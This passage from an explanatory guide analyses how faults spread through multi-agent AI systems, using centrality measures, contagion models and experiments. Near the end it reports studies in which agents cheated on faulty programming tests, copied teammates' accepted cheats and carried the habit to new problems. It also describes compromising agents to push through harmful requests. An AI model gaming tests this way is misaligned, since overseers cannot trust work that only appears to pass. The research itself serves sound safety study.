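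A team can estimate how sensitive its ranking is to missing arrows. Martin and Niemeyer (2019), in *Influence of measurement errors on networks*, propose treating the measured network as if it were complete, repeatedly deleting links from it and checking how much the scores change. A team that thinks it has missed a tenth of its arrows would delete a tenth at random, rank the components again and repeat this many times. Components that almost always stay in the top eight are safe choices for the watch list, and those that are there only some of the time need a closer look. The estimate is less dependable for small or sparse networks, and many agent deployments are both. The method also cannot reveal an arrow like the one from L to D, so the team should run the ranking with the possible arrows added as well.

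### Filling the gaps from totals

Bank regulators often have much less information. They may know each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, but not which banks it dealt with. Several methods estimate the missing links from these totals. In *The missing links*, Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017) tested seven of them on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions where the authorities knew the true links. They gave each method only the totals and compared the network it produced with the real one. Because the data were confidential, each authority ran the code itself and shared only summary results.

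No method was best at everything. The one that used as few links as possible was usually best at identifying which banks were linked. Methods that spread lending across many links tended to be better at estimating the amounts. They also found most of the real links, but only because they assumed that almost every bank lent to almost every other.

Anand and colleagues also compared how well the methods ranked the banks by DebtRank, which estimates how much interbank lending would be at risk if one bank failed. The methods that spread lending widely did best here too. They infer from this that DebtRank depends more on the size of the loans than on the exact pattern of links. However, the comparison only shows which method was most accurate, and even that method may have been fairly inaccurate.

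Mastromatteo, Zarinelli and Marsili (2011), in *Reconstruction of financial networks for robust estimation of systemic risk*, had found that maximum entropy, the standard way of spreading lending widely, severely underestimates the risk of contagion. The two findings are compatible, because a method can put banks in roughly the right order and still greatly underestimate the damage they could do. They also developed an algorithm that searches through the networks consistent with the available data and can look for the most fragile ones, which gives a practical upper limit on the risk.

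A team can face a similar problem when a supplier runs part of its system. The supplier's bill may show how many calls each agent made and how many each tool received, but not which agent called which tool. These totals are less informative than they are in banking, because a tool can send the same document to any number of agents, while a bank cannot lend the same money to two borrowers. It would be better to ask the supplier for traces. If the supplier refuses, the team can still use the idea of an upper limit, by drawing every arrow that the permissions allow in the supplier's part of the system and seeing which components move into the top eight.

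## Scoring components by their position in the map

Once a team has a map, a computer can score every component on it in seconds. Choosing a measure is harder, because each is based on different assumptions about how trouble spreads. Even in the seven-component claims example, the top-ranked component can be the document store (D), the coordinator (C) or the payment agent (P), depending on the measure.

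### Degree and reach

The degree of a component is the number of arrows that touch it:

degree(v) = in(v) + out(v)

Here in(v) counts the arrows that arrive at component v, and out(v) counts those that leave it. In the claims example, R, C, A and D each have degree 3, L has 2, and S and P have 1 each. Degree counts only direct connections, and it treats a component that receives three inputs as equal to one that supplies three others. Comparing out(v) alone breaks the tie in favour of D, which supplies three components, while C supplies two and R, A and S supply one each.

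Reach counts everything downstream:

reach(v) = the number of other components that some path from v leads to

S and D have a reach of 5, R has 4, C has 3, A has 1, and L and P have none. Reach assumes that every component passes on a faulty input at full strength, so it gives the worst case for faults that travel along the arrows. Reach is also less useful when the map has loops. If the letter writer L saves its letters in D, then D, R, C and L can all reach one another, and all four have a reach of 5.

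### Betweenness

Betweenness, which scores a component by the shortest paths that run through it, has this formula:

betweenness(v) = Σ n(s, t, v) / n(s, t)

Here n(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, n(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers every pair of components other than v with a path from s to t. For example, the only shortest path from S to P runs through R, C and A, so this pair adds 1 to each of their scores. The totals are 6 for C, 5 for R, 4 for A and 0 for the rest.

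Like any pure source, D has no incoming arrows, so it can't lie between two other components. A team that used betweenness to decide what to audit would leave out every read-only database and outside feed, however much depended on them. Betweenness is better suited to placing checks, although its assumption about shortest paths matters there too. The shortest path from D to P goes through A alone, so that pair adds nothing to the scores of R and C, even though policy wording from D can also mislead the assessor through R's summary.

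### Eigenvector and Katz centrality

Some measures give a component a higher score if the components it feeds have high scores themselves. The simplest is eigenvector centrality:

x(v) = (1/λ) × Σ x(w)

The sum runs over every component w that v feeds, and λ is a constant that makes all the equations hold at once. The calculation can't rank the components on the claims map because they all score zero. P scores zero because it feeds nothing, and A scores zero because it feeds only P. C and R then score zero as well, followed by S and D. The same happens on any map without loops, which includes every unrolled map.

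A single feedback arrow changes the result. If the assessor reports back to the coordinator, D scores 2; S, R, C and A each score 1; and L and P score zero. Ignoring the direction of the arrows also avoids the breakdown, but it gives the search tool S, which can affect five components, the same score as the payment agent P, which can affect none.

Where agents do talk in loops, eigenvector centrality has some theoretical support, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses it to identify the most dangerous starting point for an error. But it does not account for differences between agents. *Constraint-Induced Redistribution of Social Influence in Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of agents in a ring, where every agent has the same eigenvector centrality. If one agent in the model differs from the rest, the others' influence changes by an amount that depends on their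 distance from it, and its own influence changes too.

Katz centrality works without loops, because a component gets some credit for each connection regardless of where it leads:

K(v) = a × Σ (1 + K(w))

The sum again runs over every component w that v feeds, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts influence at each step. With a at 0.5, D scores 2.31, C 1.25, R 1.13, S 1.06 and A 0.50, while L and P score zero. D's score is the sum of 0.5 for each of its three direct arrows, 0.25 for each of its two routes with two steps, 0.125 for each of its two routes with three steps, and 0.0625 for its one route with four steps.

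D comes first for every value of a. The next three are ordered C, R, S when a is below about 0.62 and S, R, C when it is above, because a larger a means a smaller discount, which favours components at the start of long chains. If the map has loops, a must also stay below 1/λ, where λ is the constant from eigenvector centrality, or the scores grow without limit.

A Katz score adds up the routes a fault can take, so it does not estimate how many components the fault will affect. A fault in D can reach the assessor directly or through R and C, and both routes add to D's score, although the assessor is only one component.

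### PageRank and the k-core

PageRank began as a way to rank web pages:

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/out(u)

N is the number of components, and d is usually 0.85. The sum runs over every component u with an arrow to v. Each component shares its score equally among those it points to, and each also gets a small minimum score. A component that points to nothing, such as P, passes on none of its score, which leaves the total below 1. The last step is therefore to rescale all the scores to add up to 1.

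On the web, PageRank counts a link in favour of the page it leads to. The arrows in a dependency map run from supplier to user, so running PageRank on the map as drawn favours components at the end of the supply chain. The payment agent comes first with 0.21, and D and S come last with 0.07 each. To find the components whose faults spread, a team has to reverse every arrow before running PageRank, so that each component passes its score to its suppliers. D then comes first with 0.24, followed by R with 0.20.

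Reversed PageRank divides influence equally among an agent's inputs, so each of ten inputs counts a tenth as much as a sole input would. This doesn't suit the assessor, because one false exclusion in the policy wording could lead it to refuse a valid claim, however accurate the claim file is. Dividing influence this way may suit an agent that averages opinions.

A k-core is the largest group of components in which each has at least k connections to others in the group, in either direction. To find it, a team removes every component with fewer than k connections, then repeats this with the remaining components until there are none to remove. A component's k-shell score is the largest k at which it survives. In the claims example, S and P score 1 and the other five components score 2. The measure is meant for large networks with a dense centre, where text can travel by many routes, and a team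 can learn very little from it about a map this small.

| Component | Degree | Reach | Betweenness | Katz (a = 0.5) | PageRank as drawn | PageRank reversed | k-shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, web search | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D, document store | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 2 |
| R, research agent | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C, coordinator | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 2 |
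| A, assessor | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 2 |
| L, letter writer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 2 |
| P, payment agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 1 |

Katz centrality and reversed PageRank are the most sensible measures here for finding where a false claim would do the most damage, and both give D the highest score. Someone following the rule of watching the coordinator would watch C instead.

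Some designers add several measures together. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a proposed defence for agent systems, sums each agent's scaled degree, betweenness and closeness, and audits the agents with the highest totals. The total is hard to interpret when the measures rest on conflicting assumptions. On the claims map, the betweenness term would add 0.20 to C's total and nothing to D's, only because D is a source.

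### Which measures find the best spreaders

Network scientists have compared these measures by simulating outbreaks on real networks. *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues, 2010) used four social networks, including friendships among 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal and contacts between hospital patients in Sweden. The team simulated infections starting from one node at a time and compared the average outbreak size with the starting node's degree, betweenness and k-shell.

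Nodes in the deepest shells started the largest outbreaks, and nodes in the same shell started outbreaks of about the same size whatever their degree. Betweenness was the worst predictor of outbreak size. Many hubs were at the edge of the network, where they started only small outbreaks. When Kitsak and colleagues rewired a network at random but kept each node's degree, the hubs all moved to the core, and k-shell and degree gave much the same ranking.

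The advantage of k-shell also disappeared when an outbreak started from several nodes at once. Choosing nodes by degree worked better, because nodes in the deepest shell tend to be neighbours and so infect the same part of the network. Choosing high-scoring nodes with no direct links to one another worked better still.

Pei and Makse (2013), in *Spreading dynamics in complex networks*, found a related difference in records of how information spread on LiveJournal. Degree better identified people who took part in the spreading, and k-shell better identified those with a large influence.

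Radicchi and Castellano had concluded that a network's shape alone could not identify the best spreaders. They later measured how close it comes in *Systematic comparison between methods for the detection of influential spreaders* (Erkol, Castellano and Radicchi, 2019). The study tested 16 position-based measures on 100 real networks of 100 to 30,000 nodes, using each measure to select up to 5% of the nodes as starting points. The benchmark was a greedy algorithm, the same kind of simulation-based selection as in the earlier study.

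The best single measure was adaptive degree, which selects the node with the most connections, sets it aside, and recounts connections before selecting the next. At the threshold where outbreaks take off, outbreaks starting from the nodes it selected were 96% as large as those from the greedy algorithm's nodes. The best combinations of three measures reached 98%. At twice the threshold, all the measures performed about equally well.

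These results support starting with a simple count and being sceptical of elaborate scores. However, the percentages make every measure look better than it is, because even random selection always scored above 60%. All 100 networks were undirected, and every link had the same chance of passing on the infection. In the claims example, an undirected count cannot distinguish D from R, C and A.

### Whether agent populations have hubs

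Counting connections is useful only if some agents have many more than others. The best public evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 where AI agents post and comment. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses a snapshot from about five days after the launch, with 209,504 links among 22,021 agents. The median agent had 5 links, the average was 19, and the most connected agent had 16,879. The deepest k-core contained 140 agents, each linked to at least 49 others in the group.

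In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in the first twelve days. Only 1% of links ran both ways, compared with 13% in Li and colleagues' data, which also included replies to comments. The site gave Price and colleagues at most 100 comments per post, so their data understate how connected the most popular authors were.

As on the claims map, the choice of measure changed which agents ranked highest. Li and colleagues found that an agent's betweenness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the number of agents it commented on or replied to, but only 0.60 with the number that responded to it. Betweenness would therefore tend to select prolific commenters. Price and colleagues listed the 20 agents that commented most on popular authors and the 20 authors that attracted the most comments from such agents, and no agent appeared on both lists.

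Both teams drew arrows from the commenter to the author. A dependency map would draw them from author to commenter, because the commenter has presumably read the post. PageRank on the teams' networks already favours authors whose words enter other agents' inputs, so a team that reversed the arrows out of habit would get the wrong ranking. If the author then reads the comment, the dependency map also needs an arrow from commenter to author.

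Attracting comments is also weak evidence of influence. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes the early activity as closer to parallel reactions than to sustained conversation. Some of the accounts may have belonged to people, since the site did little to verify who was posting. Moltbook shows that very uneven networks can form among agents within days, but hubs in a company are more likely to be designed, as Uber's gateway was.

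### Placing stubborn agents in a simulated population

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's position affects how much it can change a group. The agents play the naming game, in which two agents meet, each chooses one of two words, and both succeed if the words match. An agent's choice depends on its last five meetings.

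Querying a language model for every meeting would have been too expensive. Passaro and colleagues instead used tables from earlier work that give the probability of each word for every possible memory. The tables cover four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The experiment had five steps:

1. They connected 10,000 simulated agents in a network and gave them all memories of agreeing on one word.
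2. They replaced some of them with committed agents, which always used the other word and never changed.
3. They put the committed agents at the hubs, in random positions or at the nodes with the fewest links.
4. They ran each version 200 times and recorded how often the population switched to the committed agents' word.
5. They adjusted the number of committed agents to find the smallest share that succeeded in at least half the runs.

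The table gives the median share over 88 cases, which combine the four models, eleven pairs of words and both directions of change.

| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random | At low-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uneven (average of 8.6 links, maximum of 100) | 2.6% | 16% | 35% |
| Nearly even (average of 4.8 links) | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

The share needed to overturn a population's preferred word was never larger with placement at hubs than at random positions, and never larger at random positions than at low-degree ones. The gap was much wider on the uneven network, as expected if connections are what matter. The threshold also depended heavily on the model. With random placement on the uneven network, the median was 15% for GPT-4o and 37% for QwQ-32B.

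Hubs may have had more opportunities to repeat their word, because an agent's number of meetings in the simulation was proportional to its number of links. A rough check using the published figures shows that committed agents fill a similar share of the places in all meetings under each of the three placements. On the uneven network, agents with 36 or more links make up 2.5% of the population and average 55 links, over six times the overall average. Committed agents in the top 2.6% of positions therefore fill about 16% of the places. With random placement, 16% of agents fill 16% of the places. When committed agents are placed at low-degree nodes, they make up 35% of the population, have four or five links each, and fill between 16% and 18% of the places.

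Judging by these medians, the population switches once committed agents fill about one place in six, wherever they sit. If so, counting messages in run-time traces would find the same agents without a map. Passaro and colleagues ran a related control for how conventions first form. They reshuffled everyone's partners before each meeting but kept the number of links the same. By the later stages, the hubs' head start was almost unchanged, which also suggests that hubs matter because they interact more.

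The experiment is the largest test so far of how position affects agent behaviour, but it differs greatly from a working deployment. The models are old, and the task of choosing between two words is very simple. Degree was the only measure tested, on networks where influence ran both ways along every link. Even the 2.6% figure means 260 stubborn agents acting together, whereas a team is often worried about one faulty component.

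### Tests on small teams of agents

Experiments that run language models directly use far fewer agents but cover a wider range of tasks. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that putting the strongest agents in the best-connected positions, rather than at the edge, improved coordination by 1.5 points in groups of 8 and 10.6 points in groups of 50. On a network with weak hubs the advantage shrank, and in one test it reversed, although the reversal may have been chance. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), an attacker at the hub of a star-shaped network had an advantage, and scaling up the system reduced it but did not remove it.

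How a hub weighs its inputs also matters. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 claims that professional fact-checkers had settled. In one arrangement, six agents sent their verdicts to the seventh, the hub, which made the decision. With GPT-4o, the hub was right 69% of the time when it relied entirely on the others and 82% when it gave most of the weight to its own view. Every centrality score was the same in both cases because the map had not changed.

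*Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) describes a more direct test of damage, in which the researchers compromised agents in different positions and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. In a chain with a Solver, a Verifier, a Corrector and a Decider, compromising the Solver raised the success rate from 18% to 43%, and compromising any of the other three made less difference. In a system where several Analyzers reported to a Synthesizer, compromising the Synthesizer raised the rate from 20% to 53%, and compromising a single Analyzer raised it only modestly.

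If the Solver works first, as its name suggests, reach ranks the chain correctly, because the Solver's output can affect every other agent. Reach misranks the hierarchy, because the Synthesizer feeds no other agent and so scores zero, even though it writes the answer that leaves the system. The payment agent in the claims example is in the same position. *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) points out that centrality reflects a system's structure and not what its agents do. A team therefore has to read the scores alongside its record of permissions.

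In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) studied how slanted opinions spread through small networks of agents, using maps with the same arrow convention as a dependency map. They slanted one agent's inputs at a time and measured the change in the final outputs. The change was larger when the agent could reach more of the outputs, and when it was central rather than at the edge. Agents with many inputs passed on less of the slant, because their other inputs diluted the slanted ones. This gives some support for dividing influence among suppliers, as reversed PageRank does. But the finding applies to agents that someone manipulates through their inputs, and many good inputs may not help if the agent itself is faulty.

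A team using Katz centrality has to choose the value of a, the rate at which a fault weakens from one step to the next, because none of the position-based measures can supply it. *Topology Matters* (2025) measured how often an attacking agent obtained private information from another agent's memory. In a chain of six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 21.8% between neighbours, 13.5% at two steps, 6.4% at three and 1.3% at five. The rate fell by roughly half per step, in line with the value of 0.5 in the worked example.

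Liu and colleagues found much less weakening in a writing team with a planner, a drafter and a reviser. When they gave a slanted instruction only to the planner, the slant reached the final text almost undiminished. They also measured how closely an agent's stated values followed the average of what it read, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the agent moved in step with it. The same model scored 0.28 for one value and 0.98 for another. This measure is not identical to a, but the two figures fall well on either side of 0.62, the point at which C, R and S change places on the claims map. The same seven components could therefore need a different ranking depending on what the faulty text is about.

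## Modelling how errors and bad habits spread

A Katz score applies one discount rate to the whole map, so it cannot describe an agent that adopts nearly all of one kind of text but much less of another. Contagion models let a team set a separate adoption probability for each arrow. They also estimate how many other components a fault is likely to affect, which the team can check with a test.

### Expected spread on the claims map

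The simplest contagion model is the independent cascade. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, applied it in 2003 to a marketing problem, in which a company gives free samples to a few people and hopes that they will persuade their friends. With a fault in place of a product, it works as follows:

1. The fault starts at one component.
2. A newly affected component gets one chance to pass the fault along each of its outgoing arrows. The attempt along the arrow from v to w succeeds with probability p(v, w), whatever has happened elsewhere.
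3. Each component that takes up the fault gets its own chances in the next step.
4. The process stops when a step adds no new components.

Kempe and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that makes the calculation easier. They toss a weighted coin for every arrow in advance and erase the arrows that fail. The fault then affects exactly the components it can still reach from its starting point. The claims map has eight arrows, so a computer can check all 256 possible outcomes. On a map with thousands of arrows, a team would average over a large random sample of outcomes.

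Suppose every arrow in the claims example has a probability of 0.5 and the fault starts in the document store, D. It reaches the research agent R half the time and the coordinator C a quarter of the time. It can reach the assessor A directly, with probability 0.5, or through R and C, with probability 0.125. Both routes fail with probability 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375, so A picks up the fault with probability 0.5625. The letter writer L has the same two kinds of route and the same probability, and the payment agent P picks up the fault half as often as A does. The five probabilities add up to an expected spread of 2.16.

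| Component | Expected spread at 0.5 | Katz at 0.5 | Expected spread at 0.9 | Katz at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, document store | 2.16 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 6.43 |
| C, coordinator | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| R, research agent | 1.13 | 1.13 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| S, web search | 1.06 | 1.06 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| A, assessor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| L, letter writer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, payment agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

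Only D's Katz score and expected spread differ, because only D can reach the same component by more than one route. Katz counts that component more than once, but expected spread doesn't. The gap is small at 0.5, but at 0.9 D's Katz score is 6.43, even though D can reach only five components.

Correcting the double counting doesn't change the order here, but giving the arrows different probabilities can. Suppose the insurer moves the research agent (R) to a model that accepts its inputs more readily, so that R picks up a fault from either input with probability 0.9. The expected spread of the search tool (S) then rises from 1.06 to 1.91, which moves S from fourth place to second.

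Kempe and colleagues also let some nodes count for more than others. If an error that reaches the payment agent matters ten times as much as one that reaches any other component, A ranks first with 5.00 and D second with 4.69. P still scores zero because the sum leaves out the component where the fault starts. For choosing several components, Kempe and colleagues proved that a greedy algorithm, like the one Erkol and colleagues used as a benchmark, selects a group whose expected spread is at least about 63% of the best possible group's.

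### When a small error keeps growing

In an independent cascade each arrow gets one try, and nothing ever recovers. Agents that talk in rounds may repeat an error many times, and they may also drop it. *From Spark to Fire* models both. It writes s(i, t) for the chance that agent i holds the error in round t, β for the chance that one affected supplier passes it on in one round, and δ for the chance that an agent drops it:

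s(i, t+1) = (1 − δ) × s(i, t) + (1 − s(i, t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β × s(j, t))]

The product Π runs over every agent j that feeds i. The left-hand term covers agents that held the error and kept it, and the rest covers agents that picked it up from at least one supplier. The condition for early growth follows in four steps:

1. While the error is rare, every s is small, so 1 − s(i, t) is close to 1.
2. For the same reason, the square bracket is close to β × Σ s(j, t), the simple sum over suppliers.
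3. The update becomes s(i, t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) × s(i, t) + β × Σ s(j, t). Repeating the sum over suppliers, round after round, eventually multiplies the total by a steady factor, the map's largest eigenvalue, ρ. This is the λ of eigenvector centrality.
4. Each round therefore multiplies the amount of error by roughly 1 − δ + βρ. The error grows if this exceeds 1, which means βρ > δ.

If every agent in a network exchanges messages with k others, ρ equals k. On a map without loops, such as the claims map, ρ is zero for the same reason that every eigenvector score is zero, so the condition can never hold there, however easily the agents pick up errors from each other.

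The same paper fitted β and δ to groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 runs of each layout. The eigenvalues in the table follow from how the agents are connected in each layout.

| Layout | Connections | Largest eigenvalue | β | δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
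| Layered with back-links | Chain plus random reverse arrows | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | Every agent to every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

According to the condition, an error should not grow in the plain chain, yet it reached 92% of the agents. The two results are mathematically consistent because the condition concerns errors that reinforce themselves over many rounds, while an error can reach every agent in a chain in a single pass. But a team that used the condition as a safety check would have approved that layout.

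In the other layered layout, each link in the chain had a 30% chance of gaining a reverse arrow. The eigenvalue is zero if no reverse arrows appeared (a 24% chance) and between 1 and 1.73 otherwise. A single reverse arrow is enough to meet the condition easily, yet the error spread less in this layout than in the plain chain.

A loop in the map makes ρ at least 1, and the correction rates are so low that βρ then always exceeds δ. For these agents, testing whether βρ exceeds δ therefore does little more than test for a loop. The size of the difference between βρ and δ is more informative than its sign. When the team added a message-checking layer to a star-shaped system, β fell from 0.42 to 0.07. The product βρ still exceeded δ by 0.12, but the error reached only 18% of agents instead of 80%. *From Spark to Fire* describes the indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

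The condition gives a single result for a whole map, so it can't rank components. The paper uses the eigenvector to rank them. It also compared starting points for errors in two star-shaped systems, built with the frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph. Errors that began at the hub reached 100% of agents in both systems, while those that began at an outer agent reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Position clearly mattered, but the hub of a star can be identified without an eigenvector.

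On maps with one-way arrows, the paper's formula as written gives higher scores to agents that an error is likely to reach. A team has to reverse the arrows to find the best spreaders, as with PageRank. Reversing them makes no difference in a star, because every arrow runs both ways.

The two frameworks also behaved differently despite their identical layout. In logs of attacks on both, the fitted β was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. The error got into the finished work in 42% of CrewAI tasks and nearly 100% of LangGraph tasks. Both systems easily meet the growth condition.

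### Whether extra links add risk

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) show in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that whether a new link adds risk depends on what happens to a sender's messages when it gains a recipient. The growth condition makes every new link look like a risk or at best harmless, because adding links can never lower ρ. Niu, Shu and Zhao calculate R, the growth factor for an error that is still rare. The error tends to die out if R is below 1 and to grow if R is above 1.

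If each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, τ, and an exposed agent adopts the error with probability q, then R = q × τ × ρ. In a network where every agent has k neighbours, ρ equals k, so doubling the number of links doubles R.

If each sender instead divides a fixed total, b, among its recipients, then R = q × b. An agent with k recipients gives each of them b/k, so the k cancels. Neither the density nor the shape of the network then affects the threshold, provided that every agent has at least one recipient. The claims map doesn't meet this condition, because L and P have no recipients.

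Real deployments probably contain both arrangements, since a document store broadcasts to all its readers while a coordinator may hand each case to only one worker. Counting such a coordinator's outgoing arrows would overrate it, a mistake that counting its messages would avoid. In the naming-game simulations, too, much of the hubs' power seemed to come from having more meetings.

The threshold alone doesn't determine how likely an outbreak is. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven adopted the error. With q at two-thirds and a fixed exposure per link, the chance of an outbreak rose from 27% at 16 neighbours to 58% at 30. When the total exposure per sender was fixed instead, R stayed at 1.2 throughout, but the chance of an outbreak still varied between 16% and 28%.

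Links also help, because an agent with more neighbours can compare more answers. In one worked example, each agent's own answer is right 65% of the time and agents take a majority vote. An agent then needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12, that many links push R above 1 once q passes 0.52, and beyond that point no network can both reach 90% accuracy and keep errors from growing. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same model may not, so it probably overstates how much the extra links improve accuracy.

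Niu and colleagues then ran a small test with six grok-4.3 agents, using 36 invented questions and a fixed exposure per link. They counted how many of the starting agent's neighbours adopted its false answer.

| Neighbours per agent | Average number of neighbours that adopted | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

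The constant 0.333 comes from the design of the test, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and a neighbour's report always had a stated reliability of 0.80. Two of the six private sources were below 0.80, one was equal to it and three were above. The model followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions, so exactly a third of exposed agents adopted the false answer. The test shows that grok-4.3 can follow a rule about reliability, but not how readily it would believe another agent without such a rule.

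The design also explains why the damage levelled off. In the 12 questions that the team followed to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had either four or five. On average, only a third of the other agents could be persuaded, and four neighbours each were enough for the false answer to reach all of that third.

### When one exposure is not enough

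All of these models treat spread as a simple contagion, in which a single exposure can be enough. Sociologists call a behaviour a complex contagion if people take it up only after seeing several others do it, as with joining a protest or adopting an unfamiliar technology. Complex contagion changes which nodes matter, because a behaviour may be unable to spread between two nodes even when a path on the map connects them.

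Suppose that in the claims example a component picks up a fault only when two of its suppliers have it. No single component can then spread a fault on its own, so D's expected spread falls from 2.16 to zero. The worst pair is D and C, which together supply the assessor and the letter writer. The coordinator and the payment agent can't pick up a fault from other components, because each has only one supplier.

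*Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* (Guilbeault and Centola, 2021) introduces a centrality measure for contagions that can require more than one exposure. A node's neighbourhood is the node together with its direct contacts. The width of the bridge from node i's neighbourhood to node j's is the number of nodes in j's neighbourhood that also belong to i's or have a link into it. The contagion can cross if the width is at least the number of exposures that j needs. A node's complex centrality is the average length of the chains of sufficiently wide bridges that start from its neighbourhood, with a zero for every node that no chain reaches.

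Betweenness gives high scores to brokers, people who connect two otherwise separate groups. A complex contagion spreads only to people who are exposed to it by several sources, so a broker is a poor place to start one, because people in the other group hear from only the broker. A hub has a similar weakness if its contacts don't know one another.

Guilbeault and Centola simulated outbreaks on 74 friendship networks from American schools, setting the number of exposures needed for adoption at between two and six. They started each outbreak from a chosen node and just enough of its neighbours for it to spread. Starting from the nodes with the highest complex centrality produced more adopters than starting from those with the highest degree, betweenness, eigenvector, k-core or percolation scores. Many of the nodes with the highest complex centrality had low scores on these usual measures. When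 one exposure was enough, outbreaks reached the whole network from every starting point.

In records of how a microfinance programme spread through 43 Indian villages, neighbours of the households with the highest complex centrality were the most likely to join. However, these are two-way networks of people, and whether the measure suits agents depends on whether agents need repeated exposure to pick up an error or bad habit.

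Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told small language models how many of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely the models were to accept it too. As the number of accepting peers grew, the probability stayed low, rose steeply around a threshold and levelled off, which is typical of complex contagion. For a plausible forecast, the models had an even chance of accepting it when three expert peers had done so, but with unreliable peers it took more than nine. Instructions had an even larger effect. Agents told to be credulous accepted the forecast after a single peer had, while those told to be highly sceptical never accepted it.

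The same study connected 30 agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other, and in random networks with the same number of links. Near the tipping point, the belief reached an average of 67% of agents in the clustered networks and 43% in the random ones. Complex contagion predicts wider spread in clustered networks because clustering provides the repeated exposure it requires.

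Banerjee and Moghaddas found that once a belief had taken over, it persisted even after they removed the permanent believers who had made it spread. A model with one constant correction rate, such as δ above, would not reproduce this. The finding suggests that checks are more useful before agents agree than after.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

In the largest experiment on agents, bad habits did not spread by complex contagion, although bad habits among coworkers are a standard example of it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study cheating on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled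 accepted or rejected.

One of the experiments varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | Cheated with none in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example of cheating had most of the effect. If each further example had persuaded the same share of the remaining agents, three would have raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate to about 89%, well above the actual 68%. Extra examples therefore added less than an independent cascade predicts, whereas complex contagion requires them to add more. Some agents may never cheat on certain problems, however many examples they see.

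In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. At the other extreme, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated with no example to copy. A ranking of starting points isn't much use when so many agents develop the habit on their own.

The adoption probability also depended on factors that no map records. Copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68% when the model was told, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. This is a concern for oversight because rejecting bad work did not stop other agents from learning from it.

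Agents also carried the habit over to new work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. On an unrolled map, most of the habit therefore passed along the arrow from an agent to its own later copy, and clearing the conversation removed most of it.

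To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

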